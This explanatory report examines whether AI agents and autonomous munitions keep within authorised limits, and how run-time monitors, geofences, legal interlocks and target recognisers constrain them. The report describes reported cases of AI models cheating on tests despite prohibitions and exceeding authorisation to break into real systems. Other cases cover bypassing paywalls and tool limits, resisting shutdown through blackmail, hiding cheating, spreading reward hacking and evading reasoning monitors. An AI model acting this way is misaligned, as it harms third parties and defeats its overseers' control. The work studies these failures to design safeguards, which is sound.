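### What a written prohibition achieves

Many of these agents had no explicit instruction against the shortcut they took. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether such an instruction would prevent cheating, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to recover a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system. Every model tried every task under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. One set included no special instruction about cheating. Another told the model to solve the task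 legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% (about 167 of 506 runs) to 8.5% (43 runs). Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models the warnings appeared to increase cheating, though some of this may be chance. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so one extra case changes its rate by more than four percentage points.

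Under the stricter instructions, the models also cheated differently, searching the web less and probing the test's own infrastructure more. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone similarly switched targets from its operator to the communication tower.

A smaller experiment shows that it also matters who states the prohibition. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated several incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for information about a fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. It had not been told which systems it was allowed to attack.

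When the researchers replayed the session and questioned Opus 4.7, it identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also answered that it was authorised to go in. Its reasoning was that a system it could reach, with the right name, must be part of the exercise. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, it acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not. Without that prompting, it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays.

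The researchers then changed what the model saw and counted how often it acted against the real company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
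| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A statement about permission made a large difference, especially when it came from the operator, but more evidence about the target made almost none. In munitions terms, better identification would not have helped, because the model had already identified the target correctly and assumed that its authority extended that far. The percentages are all consistent with samples of 48 replays. If that was the sample size, the true rate for the last row could still be about 6%, even though the observed rate was zero.

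### When the only solution is out of bounds

The munition whose box was empty at 17:50 had no permitted way to score a hit. Anthropic tested AI models in a similar situation, using security exercises on a simulated internet that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% rate implies for real systems.

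During an incident on the real internet, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When the researchers replayed the session with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a configuration error kept the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the session, and between attempts it broke into systems belonging to other people. A single case can't establish why it did this, but it suggests checking that a mission has an acceptable way to end without a target, and that this way works. For a munition, this would be a way to land or to destroy itself harmlessly.

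AISI saw similar behaviour in a test with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less dramatic cases from the company's everyday use, in which models worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude reached data behind a fee or an access token, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own browsing tool. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without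 Authorisation* reports that in one case it obtained vote totals that the state of Georgia normally sells. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. The cases were picked out of a large body of use, without a count of how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works around one.

In other experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them, occasionally even through blackmail. However, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests.

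Barriers outside the model worked better than instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports on a search through recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, the search found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits resources outside it. Nothing outside the sandbox was compromised, but models did make use of gaps where staff had configured it wrongly, the same kind of gap as a no-strike zone entered at the wrong coordinates.

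Monitors also differ in what they examine. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Separate monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A run-time monitor for a weapon would do better to check position, time and target independently than to rely on the controller's interpretation of them.

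### Language models that choose targets

The experiments so far concern computers and data. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute put language models in charge of air strikes in a simulated war. Drinkall compared GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, then the leading models of three companies with American defence contracts. Newer models have since overtaken them.

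Each simulation had six invented nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each nation picked three actions from a menu of 30, which included messages, de-escalation and 15 kinds of strike. Five were against military targets and five against dual-use targets, such as bridges, ports and power facilities, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five were against civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

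| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 17.43 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 16.83 | about a third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 14.77 | 16.7% |

In each simulation, six nations take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Picking at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian and 42 dual-use strikes. All three models chose civilian targets at less than a tenth of that rate, so they clearly showed some restraint. They showed much less with dual-use targets, which they chose at 35 to 42% of the random rate. These strikes are harder to judge, because an attack on a bridge that carries military supplies can be lawful if the commander has weighed the harm to civilians.

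The civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90 amounts to 27 strikes in 30 simulations, but all 27 occurred in five simulations, an average of more than five each. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 simulations, also about five each. The models differed in how often they struck civilians at all, but once they had, they made a similar number of strikes per simulation. If the same held for real systems, a rule that suspended all strikes after the first breach would prevent most later breaches.

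Restraint weakened as the simulated crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks, from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and strikes on civilian targets became more frequent. Drinkall acknowledges that the casualty figures are rough, so the rise mainly indicates a shift towards kinds of target where a strike would kill more people. This shift may partly reflect retaliation, since each nation was responding to five others run by the same model.

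The benchmark doesn't show how far instructions would have changed these choices, because no version of it added or removed a prohibition on attacking hospitals. Drinkall varied the model and the region, and region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall suspects that a menu in which half the options were strikes encouraged aggression, and asks for more testing of the prompts. The benchmark also had no human comparison group. The best available guess at the effect of instructions comes from the cybersecurity experiments, where an explicit ban removed about three-quarters of the cheating.

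Mavi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse plainly unlawful targeting orders. Drinkall cites this work and argues that refusals are not enough, because much of the risk lies in choices that nobody ordered. In the simulations, the models chose the hospital from a menu without being told to.

### Whether trained restraint carries over

Developers can't write a rule for every situation, so they also train models to behave well in sample situations and hope that the behaviour extends to new ones. Anthropic found some evidence that it does. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation that the company had kept out of the training. Biased reasoning is the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of it in that evaluation, but the same models took severely harmful actions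 in roughly 30% of the exercises with no permitted solution.

A weapons developer would probably try the direct method first. If its software struck too close to simulated clinics, the developer would add more simulated clinics to the training, and the software would do better on the next test with simulated clinics. On Kutasov's evidence, this could happen without any change in what the software does near a school or a column of refugees. Test cases written by a separate team and never shown to the developers would give a more trustworthy result.

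A weapons developer could be misled in the same way. A team that finds its software striking too close to simulated clinics would probably add more of them to the training, and the software might well do better in the next test on simulated clinics. The team still would not know how the software behaves near a school or a column of refugees. Test cases that a separate team writes and the developers never see would give a more trustworthy result.

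Agents that cheat on one task can also carry the behaviour over to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

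Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid changed only what the agents could see, without further training, so a single example was enough to overcome the restraint these models had acquired in training. This risk would apply to planning agents that read each other's work, but not to groups of munitions that share only target positions.

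### From software agents to munitions

Most loitering munitions don't reason in language, so these results are relevant mainly to the staff work before a launch. Drinkall lists American programmes that bring language models into military planning. Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, is meant to draft operations plans and orders under human oversight, initially for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Under contracts from July 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI are to develop agents for uses including planning and targeting.

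Suppose a planning agent must assign a target to each of ten munitions but finds only nine vehicles of the authorised class. The correct plan leaves one munition unused. An agent that behaved like those in Anthropic's impossible exercises might instead classify a doubtful vehicle as authorised, or move the edge of the box by a few hundred metres. The tenth munition would then follow its instructions, and any onboard monitor would detect no breach, because the breach had occurred in the planning software hours earlier.

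There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to autonomous weapons. Most of the cheating consisted of acts such as searching for published answers or reading files that the testers had left accessible. A munition that can only fly, wait or strike can't do these things, and a system that only matches targets to a profile can't reason its way to the belief that a target is simulated. The testers also chose situations likely to provoke cheating. Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An army would presumably also restrict what a planning agent can do and have an officer check the plan.

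This reply seems right for the munition itself. A cheating rate of 0.8% or 62.8% on office tasks can't be used to estimate how often a weapon would leave its authorised area. The reply is weaker for planning agents, because they would ordinarily be used to plan attacks. The officer's check also depends on reliable information in the plan, and most of the models that AISI tested would not admit to cheating.

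Some people would treat small-scale cheating as a warning about weapons. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes that view in connection with Gray Swan's results. The view is plausible, and Vaid's results give it some support, but Vaid measured carry-over only from one problem with an automated check to another. Higher stakes could also make a model more careful, particularly if the operator states them explicitly, as the note that stopped Opus 4.7 suggests.

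Researchers could run a more direct test fairly easily by giving a planning agent simulated missions, some with no valid target, and counting how often it returns an empty plan. They could also vary the wording of the no-strike rules, a comparison missing from Drinkall's benchmark, and have officers plan the same missions as a human baseline.

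## Engineering tests of enforced no-strike zones

In Anthropic's tests, a sealed environment restrained AI agents better than instructions did. Engineers can do something similar for a munition by moving its geographic limit from the software that chooses targets to a separate component. In civil aviation, such a limit is called a geofence. *Airspace Geofencing and Flight Planning for Low-Altitude, Urban, Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* distinguishes keep-in geofences, which hold an aircraft inside a volume of airspace, from keep-out geofences, which hold it outside one. In the example mission, the 10 by 10 km box is a keep-in geofence and the 500 m hospital circle is a keep-out geofence.

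Unlike a civil geofence, which limits where an aircraft flies, a no-strike zone limits what a weapon hits. A munition can fly over a hospital without harming anyone, or start its dive outside the zone and hit an ambulance inside it. The component that enforces the zone therefore has to check where the munition would strike as well as where it is.

### How a run-time monitor takes over

The usual arrangement is the Simplex design. A complex controller flies the aircraft most of the time, and a simple backup controller can perform one safe manoeuvre, such as turning away and circling over empty ground. A run-time monitor checks the complex controller's commands against the limit. If it calculates that following them for another moment could leave the backup too little room to prevent a breach, it blocks them and hands control to the backup.

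American F-16s carry a similar system, with the pilot as the complex controller. If the system predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it takes over, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The monitor works even if nobody understands the complex controller. The munition that left its empty box at 17:50 had learned the wrong goal, and its developers might never have found that out, but a monitor would still have turned it back at the boundary. The monitor also has no score in which a valuable target could outweigh the limit.

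Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of a similar arrangement at NASA, in which a highly assured system monitored a commercial autopilot that had not been assured to the same standard. The system tracked the risk of losing navigation, losing the control link, coming too close to an obstacle and losing control of the aircraft. A separate function kept track of which manoeuvres the autopilot could still perform, ranked them, and triggered one when the risk passed a set threshold. It could do this automatically or through a pilot, though a munition with a dead radio link would have only the automatic option.

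*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by the NASA researchers Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, breaks a geofence's job into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations, and act to avoid them. The researchers call this conceptually simple, but their example of a failure is a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, and ended up at Bergen Peak, Colorado, roughly 1,000 km away. In most cases a munition would run out of fuel or battery long before flying that far, but the example box is only 10 km wide, so a much shorter flight could still take it outside.

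### The barrier condition

The monitor needs a rule for when to step in. Control engineers often use a barrier condition. Let h be the distance from the munition to the edge of the zone, less a safety margin. The condition is that h must never shrink faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If k is 0.1 per second, a munition with a margin of 1,000 m may approach at up to 100 m/s. With a margin of 100 m it may approach at up to 10 m/s, and with no margin it may not approach at all. At the fastest approach allowed, it loses a constant fraction of its remaining margin each second. Starting from 1,000 m, it would have at least 368 m left after ten seconds and 50 m after thirty, and the margin would never fall below zero.

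At 190 km/h, or about 53 m/s, a munition flying straight at the hospital reaches its permitted approach speed when h is 530 m. It can't slow down much without stalling, so it has to turn. When h is 265 m, it may approach at only half its airspeed, which means flying at 60 degrees to the direct line. When h is zero, it must fly along the edge or away from it.

A turn does little at first to slow the munition's approach. After 10 degrees, the munition is still approaching at 98% of its airspeed, so a monitor that doesn't intervene until h is 530 m will act too late. Designers can include the munition's turning performance in the calculation or, more crudely, add a turning distance to the margin. Otherwise, the condition requires a manoeuvre that the munition can't fly, and the guarantee fails.

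The guarantee also assumes that h changes smoothly. An aircraft's position does, but its aim point can jump a kilometre when the software switches from one target vehicle to another. A speed limit can't prevent this jump, so the monitor also needs a yes-or-no check on every new aim point.

The barrier condition becomes useful again once the munition is following a moving vehicle, with h now measured from the aim point. Suppose a permitted vehicle drives towards the hospital at 15 m/s. With k still at 0.1, the monitor breaks off the attack when h falls to 150 m, ten seconds before h would reach zero. If the driver turns off before then, the munition has given up a permitted strike.

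### Working out the margin for the hospital

The margin has to cover everything that could put the strike somewhere other than where the monitor calculates. In an example with invented figures, the margin is 230 m: 10 m for error in the munition's position while it has satellite navigation, 20 m for error in the hospital's position on the map, 150 m for the distance the munition covers before it has turned away, and 50 m for the reach of the weapon's effects. The authorisation forbids strikes within 500 m of the hospital, so the monitor must refuse any aim point within 730 m of it.

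Suppose the munition loses satellite navigation and has to estimate its position from its own motion, with an error that grows by another 20 m each minute. The last column of the table is for the case where the hospital is in the middle of the box and the monitor applies the same margin inside the box's edges.

| Time since satellite navigation failed | Position error | Total margin | Radius closed to attack around the hospital | Share of the box still open to attack |
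| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 minutes | 10 m | 230 m | 730 m | 89% |
| 10 minutes | 210 m | 430 m | 930 m | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 610 m | 830 m | 1,330 m | 64% |
| 60 minutes | 1,210 m | 1,430 m | 1,930 m | 39% |
| 120 minutes | 2,410 m | 2,630 m | 3,130 m | 0.2% |

After two hours, the munition's full endurance, only four slivers of ground remain. Adding the errors together is pessimistic because it assumes they all point the same way. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which turns errors of 210 m and 20 m into 211 m instead of 230 m. The reduction is small here because most of the error comes from drift.

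If the designers kept the margin at 230 m throughout, drift would use it up after eleven minutes, and the monitor would still report every strike as outside the circle. A growing margin avoids this, but it makes the munition least useful where satellite signals are unreliable, which is often where commanders most want a weapon that can select its own targets. Designers would probably be pressed to assume a slower drift, but the assumed rate is a single written number that a reviewer can compare with test flights.

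### Containment trials with civil drones

The best-documented geofence of this kind is Safeguard, a small device that NASA developed for civil drones. Users can map zones around hospitals, schools, airports and power lines. If a drone crosses a boundary, Safeguard can prompt it to stop and find another route, then to make an emergency landing. If both fail, Safeguard can cut the drone's power.

Safeguard is separate from the drone's autopilot. The version NASA tested took no in-flight input from the autopilot or a radio link, and NASA designed the device to work with position sources besides GPS. One of its two output signals warns the autopilot of a predicted violation, so that the autopilot can correct itself before a more drastic response. A munition's monitor would need the same separation. If it took its position from the same receiver as the targeting software, a 600 m navigation fault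 would give both the wrong position, and the monitor would approve a strike beside the hospital.

Before a drone competition that used Safeguard to enforce its boundaries, NASA (2020) flew the device on multirotor drones, both as a passive payload and as an active system able to end the flight. The team deliberately terminated two drones in flight to measure how they fell, and used the results to predict where others would come down. The margin should include this distance, because a drone that loses power still travels some way before it hits the ground. Two falls are not many for estimating it, and both were by multirotors, which drop fairly steeply, whereas a winged munition could glide.

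Cutting the power is also a worse last resort for a weapon than for a camera drone, because an explosive then comes down somewhere nobody chose. A munition's monitor would need to make the warhead safe before cutting the power, and testers would have to show that this disarming step works as reliably as the geofence.

NASA's later work moved more of the decision-making on board. Its researchers tested software that monitors for hazards during flight, both in simulation and on small drones over a range at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. One phase ran in 2019 and 2020, and another began in 2021. The flight plans imitated parcel delivery, reconnaissance, firefighting and air taxis. These tests were closer to a munition's situation than a flight up to a fence and back, because the drones had a task that could conflict with the limit. However, nobody was trying to interfere with them.

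Flights alone would take a long time to establish a low failure rate. If a monitor stops all of 30 attempted breaches, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and only flights on which the controller tries to cross the line count towards this total. NASA therefore also ran large numbers of fast simulated flights and connected the real device to a simulator. Simulation provides enough attempts, but the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated navigation errors are.

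Aircraft flown by learned controllers would be a harder test. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Those flights showed that a learned controller can fly a fighter in a supervised test. They are weaker evidence about how a monitor would perform alone, as it would have to on a munition with no pilot to take over.

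In a convincing trial for a munition, developers would train a controller to pursue targets inside the zone and count how often the monitor failed to stop it. They should also test the monitor with a controller that had trained alongside it. That controller might learn where the monitor is slow to react, much as some language models responded to stricter rules by probing the test's infrastructure.

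### What a proof can cover

Engineers can supplement trials with formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification for every input the proof covers. NASA limited Safeguard to a small set of functions partly to make such proof feasible, and verified and validated the software to one of the agency's spacecraft standards.

A useful theorem for the hospital circle would have roughly this form: no strike will land within 500 m of the coordinates on the map if the position error stays within the assumed bound, the munition can turn as tightly as modelled, and the monitor runs on time. The proof would cover every flight that meets those conditions, including ones that no tester thought of, but not flights in which the position error exceeds the bound.

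A comparable theorem about the recogniser would be much harder to state, let alone prove. "Within 500 m of these coordinates" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of "military vehicle" in terms of pixels. That is the main reason for keeping the monitor's job as narrow as possible. A monitor that also judged whether a building looked like a hospital might prevent more bad strikes, but its designers could no longer prove much about it. They would do better to put that judgement in a second component that can also veto a strike but can't overrule the geofence.

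### The Swedish trial of January 2026

In January 2026, a small BAE Systems ALMA drone running software from the Swedish company Scaleout was tested over a snow-covered range in Sweden. It detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with an explosive. In September, Amir (2026) reported the strike in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and noted that the AI had relied on a map drawn by humans.

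According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* ("Without human intervention", 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of that article, people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never intervened, and the radio link stayed up throughout. The drone dropped its explosive instead of crashing into the vehicle, so it was not strictly a loitering munition, though its software had much the same task.

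The trial shows that a small aircraft can now carry out the whole sequence from search to strike without an operator choosing the target, but it gives little idea of how reliably. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. The result also comes from a demonstration, and BAE did not mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event, which involved about 20 start-ups and technology companies.

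The trial is even weaker evidence about geographic limits. The accounts of it give no sign that the drone ever had a reason to leave the area on its map. If the best target was inside that area, the drone would have flown the same mission with or without an enforced boundary. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a promotional text, describes onboard logic that picks targets according to mission requirements and live data about the surroundings, but does not explain what would stop the drone from picking a target outside the boundary.

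The organisers could test the boundary at little cost by parking the most valuable vehicle 200 m outside it and a less valuable one inside. They could then repeat the flight with the vehicles in different places and with the drone's position estimate deliberately degraded. A system that ranks targets by value suits this test because, if the boundary worked only as a penalty, the drone would be most likely to cross it for the highest-ranked target. The organisers could use an inert payload and keep the standby pilot.

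### Arkin's ethical governor

Before these trials, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed a separate veto over a weapon's choices. His "ethical governor" would check each strike the weapon had decided on against encoded rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It resembles a run-time monitor, but its rules cover whether a strike is lawful as well as where it takes place.

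Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticised the governor for slowing the weapon down. Musandu also argued that a finite set of rules can't anticipate every situation in a war, that the governor might block many legitimate attacks, and that humans have to adjust it because it doesn't learn.

The point about finite rules is right, but how much it matters depends on what the governor does when no rule applies. If it permits whatever its rules don't forbid, it will allow attacks in every situation its designers overlooked. If it forbids whatever they don't permit, the same oversight leads to a missed attack, which a commander may well consider a serious loss but which kills nobody outside the authorisation. The absence of learning looks more like a merit, because a governor that rewrote its rules in flight would no longer be the one that lawyers and engineers had tested.

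Musandu's alternative keeps the weapon locked until the target's characteristics satisfy preset rules. If more than one rule applies at once, the system treats this as a clash and waits for fresh data. If an attack is not forbidden but no preset rule authorises it, the system invites a human operator to carry it out. Both are sensible defaults, but another rule is hard to reconcile with them because it lets the weapon learn by observation that a target is hostile and then attack it. The weapon might wrongly classify a civilian who repeatedly drives past a checkpoint as hostile. Musandu reports no tests of the scheme.

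### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more elaborate version of the same veto. A planner would write a mission plan in the normal military format and pair paragraphs of the plan with clauses that a machine can execute. Each clause states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice that the system must give. An officer would then approve the clauses with a cryptographic signature, which would put them into force. Before each action, a component called the legal interlock would check it against the clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a commander. For some classes of attack, several designated officers would each have to agree through separate interlocks.

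Blycha and colleagues' worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone flying in mountainous terrain. Four clauses run on dedicated hardware inside the drone and test each manoeuvre, with or without a radio link. Headquarters applies two more to the drone's records when contact returns. While the drone is out of contact, its authority lapses when it reaches the limits in the mission plan. For military systems generally, these limits would cover area, period and class of target. The design has no test results, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

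The clauses for area and time would do what a geofence and a clock already do. The signature is more useful because any clause changed after an officer had approved the plan would need a new approval. The imaginary planning agent that moved the edge of the box by a few hundred metres could not do so after the officer had signed. If it moved the edge before the officer saw the plan, the officer would be signing a plan that already contained the mistake.

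The records would also help investigators. For each decision, the system would store the version of the clauses, the verdict and a digital fingerprint of the input data. Even if the onboard log was destroyed with the munition, headquarters would still have the signed clauses from before launch. Investigators could then rule out an error in the order, even if they couldn't reconstruct what the sensors had detected.

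Turning an order into clauses forces planners to settle questions that prose leaves open, such as whether the box limits the munition's position or the target's. It may also give a false sense of precision. A rule such as "take feasible precautions" has no single numerical equivalent, so whoever writes the clause has to choose one for a commander who may never have thought about it.

### A moved hospital, a surrender and a wrong map

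Suppose the hospital's staff move their patients to a school 2 km away. The geofence would still protect the empty hospital but not the school. An ethical governor with a rule against attacking hospitals would help only if the recogniser identified the school as a hospital, perhaps from an emblem on the roof. The clauses have the same weakness. Blycha and colleagues would have the interlock reject data whose origin or integrity it can't verify, but last month's hospital coordinates would pass that check because they are what the staff registered.

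A clause could instead set a maximum age for the no-strike list, such as 24 hours, and bar all attacks once the list is older than that. A machine could easily check this, and the rule would limit how long a moved hospital stays unprotected, though it would not help patients who moved an hour before the strike.

Surrender is harder to encode. A soldier who surrenders becomes unlawful to attack without moving, so every geometric check still gives the same answer. Under Musandu's rule, the weapon keeps tracking a target that complies with a demand to surrender but does not attack it. This only works if the weapon can make such a demand and recognise the reply, and a munition searching for vehicles may not be able to do either. A vehicle still matches the target profile after its crew climbs out with raised hands.

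Even with a suitable clause, the interlock would depend on a recogniser to detect surrender, and the clause would be safer if the recogniser could abstain when its confidence is low. Referring the decision to a commander is better still while the radio works. When it doesn't, the interlock has to treat the missing reply as a refusal. Planners could also avoid much of the problem by sending such munitions only against targets where surrender is unlikely, such as an unattended radar.

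None of these designs protects against a wrong map. If the no-strike list gives city-centre coordinates for the hospital, the hospital will have no protection, even though the theorem about the monitor still holds. Giving the monitor a separate processor and positioning system does not help, because it still uses the same map. A second source for the hospital's location would help, provided that a different team compiled it and did not copy the entry from the same database. The monitor could then refuse attacks near either location until somebody resolved the difference.

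## Tests of target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

A geofence can keep strikes away from a hospital, but it doesn't help the weapon distinguish a rocket launcher from a farm lorry inside the permitted area. That depends on the recogniser, the software trained to classify what the sensors detect. Developers usually report its accuracy on images similar to those it was trained on, but a battlefield can differ from those images in terrain, season, light and the vehicles on the road. Public tests, most of them civilian, give some idea of how much these differences, known as distribution shifts, reduce accuracy.

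### From an image to a confidence

The recogniser receives an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network trained on thousands of labelled examples converts the grid into one raw score for each class. Suppose the classes are military vehicle, lorry and car, and the scores are 4, 1 and 1. The usual last step, softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives confidences of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%.

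The confidences always add up to 100%, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. Suppose the munition flies over a combine harvester, which the developers never included in training, and the scores are 1, −2 and −2 because the harvester matches every class poorly. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the confidence in "military vehicle" is again 91%. Developers can add a class for everything else, but they can train it only on the other objects they thought of. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory book, argues that a model with useful confidences could output "I do not know" for such an input.

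A detector is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), about 80% of a well-calibrated detector's predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. If snow reduces a recogniser's accuracy to 60% but its confidence stays at 99%, a munition that may strike only when its estimated risk of error is at most 1% will still strike, although 40% of its identifications are wrong.

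### Cloud, darkness and new disasters

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and calibration on overhead images. They took 16 existing image models, trained a small classifier on top of each to label scenes, and degraded the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over four image collections.

| Simulated fault | Clean images | Level 3 | Level 5 |
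| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |

At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is to be expected. The models' confidence is more worrying. On clean images it differed from their accuracy by three or four percentage points on average. At cloud level 3, the gap was 40 points for models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images and 24 points for models pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and nearly all the models were overconfident. A buyer could not have used the clean results to choose the model with the best calibration under cloud, because the rankings on clean and cloudy images were almost unrelated.

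Real changes may reduce performance less than these simulated ones, or much more. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and date, on which performance fell by roughly 15 to 20%. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports larger drops in a contest to map damaged buildings from above. Every team scored far lower on two disasters that were new to it. The early leaders lost 70 to 86% of their scores, and the score of the team that won on familiar disasters fell from 0.513 to 0.069.

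Teams could submit up to 20 entries a day against one fixed test, so some of the fall probably came from tuning to that test. The second-placed team had some warning, because its score dropped from 0.267 to 0.148 when it trained on all the disasters but one and tested on the one left out. Weapons testers could leave a whole region or season out of training in the same way.

Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, consider unseen events and regions an open problem for the whole field. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that existing benchmarks for detectors that find objects in aerial images can't separate the causes of a fall in accuracy. A developer may therefore know that a recogniser does badly in a new country without knowing whether to collect more images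 of that country's soil, roofs or lorries.

The most complete failure was in poor light, in a test of three detectors that search drone images for missing people (*AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026). Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students who have published their code and results. In clear daylight, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. When the light was cut to about a twentieth, equivalent to a dim dusk, none of them found anyone. The detectors were partly at fault, because with a third of the light left, one found 45% of the people in a set of high-altitude images where another found none.

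Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. These photographs showed city streets, so darkness wasn't the only change. Retraining with moderately darkened images raised detection in the simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, depending on the detector, but on the real photographs the number of people found rose only from 2 to 4. Results in one kind of haze did not reliably predict results in another. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet one detector found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

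If a munition's recogniser misses a target, there is no strike, but if it misses civilians near a target when it is meant to detect them so that the munition can break off, the attack continues. The recogniser's output in that case is the same as it would be over an empty field. Glare instead raised a detector's false alarms, from 33 to 655 on one set of images, and each false alarm is a possible strike when a munition is searching for targets.

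### Project Maven outside the desert

The best-known military case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, told The Wire China that developers had trained the early algorithms largely on footage from the Middle East. She said that accuracy fell to 30% or less in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

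In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The algorithms could not pick out objects in snow or distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the algorithms, but this took time. Manson's figures are a journalist's account of unpublished tests, and it is unclear exactly what the percentages measure. Still, like the civil studies, they show recognition getting worse in unfamiliar conditions, and they come from a war. A munition with the same fault could dive on a burnt-out tank while medics are searching it for survivors.

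### Declining to answer

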